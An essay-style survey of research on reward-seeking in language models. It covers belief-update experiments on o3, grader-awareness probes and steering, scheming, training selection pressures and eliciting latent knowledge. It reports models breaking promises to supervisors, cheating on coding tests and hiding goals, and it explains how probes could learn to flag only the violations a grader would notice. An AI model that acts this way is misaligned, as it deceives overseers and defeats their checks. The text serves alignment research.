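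Satisfying the grader is an unusual proxy because training can't penalise it. The proxy "move right" earns less than "get the coin" if some coins are in random places, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, and does it, loses no reward however varied the training is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

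If they are right, better causal modelling could make a bad goal more likely, since a model has to understand how it is graded before it can aim at the grade. This is the clearest case in which finding that a model tracks a mechanism gives no reassurance about its goals.

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs. They generate thousands of articles, memos and papers about a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They continue a model's training on these documents, and train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. Then they give both copies ordinary coding tasks. If G is the grader, D the other party and f a feature of the code, the measure is

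R(G prefers f, D opposes f) − R(G opposes f, D prefers f),

where R is how often the code has the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers present the preferences in documents rather than state them in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. The documents need two opposing parties because models tend to infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

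The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

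| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

On average, the later model responded hardly any more strongly to conflicts between users and leadership. Remembering the documents better should have strengthened that response too, so better memory alone probably doesn't explain the model's stronger responses elsewhere.

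The method measures a model after further training, so Internò and colleagues' objection about fine-tuning on orbits applies to it too. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents could change the model in other ways. They checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

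The trend for o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, so it may not generalise. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project that tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after similar training. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

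### Looking for the grader in the activations

Højmark and colleagues describe tests that Anthropic ran on its own models, though they did not look for a representation of the grader in o3's activations. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, linear probes could distinguish training environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

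The steering result is the most informative because it suggests that the model uses this representation. But steering can also damage a model's performance generally, so a good control would steer by the same amount in unrelated directions. A model could also use a representation of the grader without having the grader's approval as a goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of their work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues note that a model can reason about its overseers and then ignore what they prefer. The maze network could likewise encode the cheese without going to it.

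Even a model that reliably seeks reward may pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, or only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its parameters. These two kinds of model behave alike while a grader is present, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish them. The two would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect that other goal.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the second kind of model, which it calls a schemer, may be less likely to survive training. A schemer needs an extra computation to check whether satisfying the grader still serves its other goal. If the model never needs that check during training, the check may gradually disappear. In the bracket networks, however, a circuit left over from early training seems to have survived when nothing in training removed it, so disuse alone may not eliminate the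 check.

### How training can spread a trait it does not reward

A trait can become more common in training without causing any reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 per cent of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, so the average success rate is 66 per cent. If one round of training reweights the attempts in proportion to their success, the share in which the model thinks about its grader rises to 0.2 × 0.9/0.66, or 27 per cent. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the same increase by dividing the covariance between success and the trait by average success: 0.048/0.66 = 0.07.

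The calculation doesn't depend on why those attempts succeed. Thinking about the grader might help, or the model might think about the grader only when it is also thinking carefully about the task. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a simple simulated policy, keeping the reward the same in every setting and varying only the trait's relation to it. Traits became more common when they correlated positively with the reward and less common when they correlated negatively. The paper also uses the equation to track traits in the outputs and activations of small language models.

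Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring such pressures. The framework separates the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can try to act on the cause of an unwanted trait. Such measurements would complement probes, which can show that a representation grew stronger during training but not what strengthened it.

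These pressures suggest that varied training could weaken some proxies while strengthening others. In CoinRun, more variety weakens "move right", because moving right stops earning the reward. But working out what a grader checks can help in almost any environment, and if the habit carries over between environments, each one strengthens it. Developers who vary the training to remove simple proxies could therefore be favouring reward-seeking. The size of the effect depends on how well the habit transfers and how much it helps, which researchers would have to measure in each training run.

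### A readout that reports what people believe

If we can't identify an agent's goal, we might still try to read from its activations what it expects its actions to cause, and block the harmful actions. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the main obstacle as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still lists it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

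Suppose a network predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The network may represent the theft, perhaps because it has to predict what the camera will show if the photograph slips, but a person watching the camera feed believes the diamond is safe.

Suppose we train a readout, such as a probe, to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the network's activations, using people's answers as labels. It could learn to report either what the network represents about the diamond or what a person watching the camera would believe. If people label 1,000 scenes and are fooled in 10 of them, the first readout disagrees with 10 labels and the second with none, so training favours the second. If we remove every scene that might have fooled someone, both readouts match all the labels, and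 we can't tell which one we have.

The usual controls for probes don't solve this. Both readouts could do better than a probe on an untrained network or on random labels, because the trained network represents what each one reports. Requiring the probe to be linear helps only if the diamond's location is linearly readable and the watcher's belief is not. In a related case, Claude's written account of its own arithmetic describes the method people use instead of the one Claude uses.

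Reward-seeking would make the problem worse. An agent that aims to satisfy its grader needs to represent what the grader will conclude as well as what happened. If we train a probe to detect when the agent breaks a promise, using the grader's verdicts as labels, it may learn to detect only the broken promises that the grader will notice.

Researchers can stage some thefts themselves, so that they know where the diamond is even when the picture is misleading. A readout that reports the watcher's belief would get these scenes wrong, so training on them would favour the other readout, just as training with a few randomly placed coins favoured the goal of reaching the coin over the goal of reaching the right-hand end. The readout would still have to work on kinds of theft that the researchers hadn't thought to stage.
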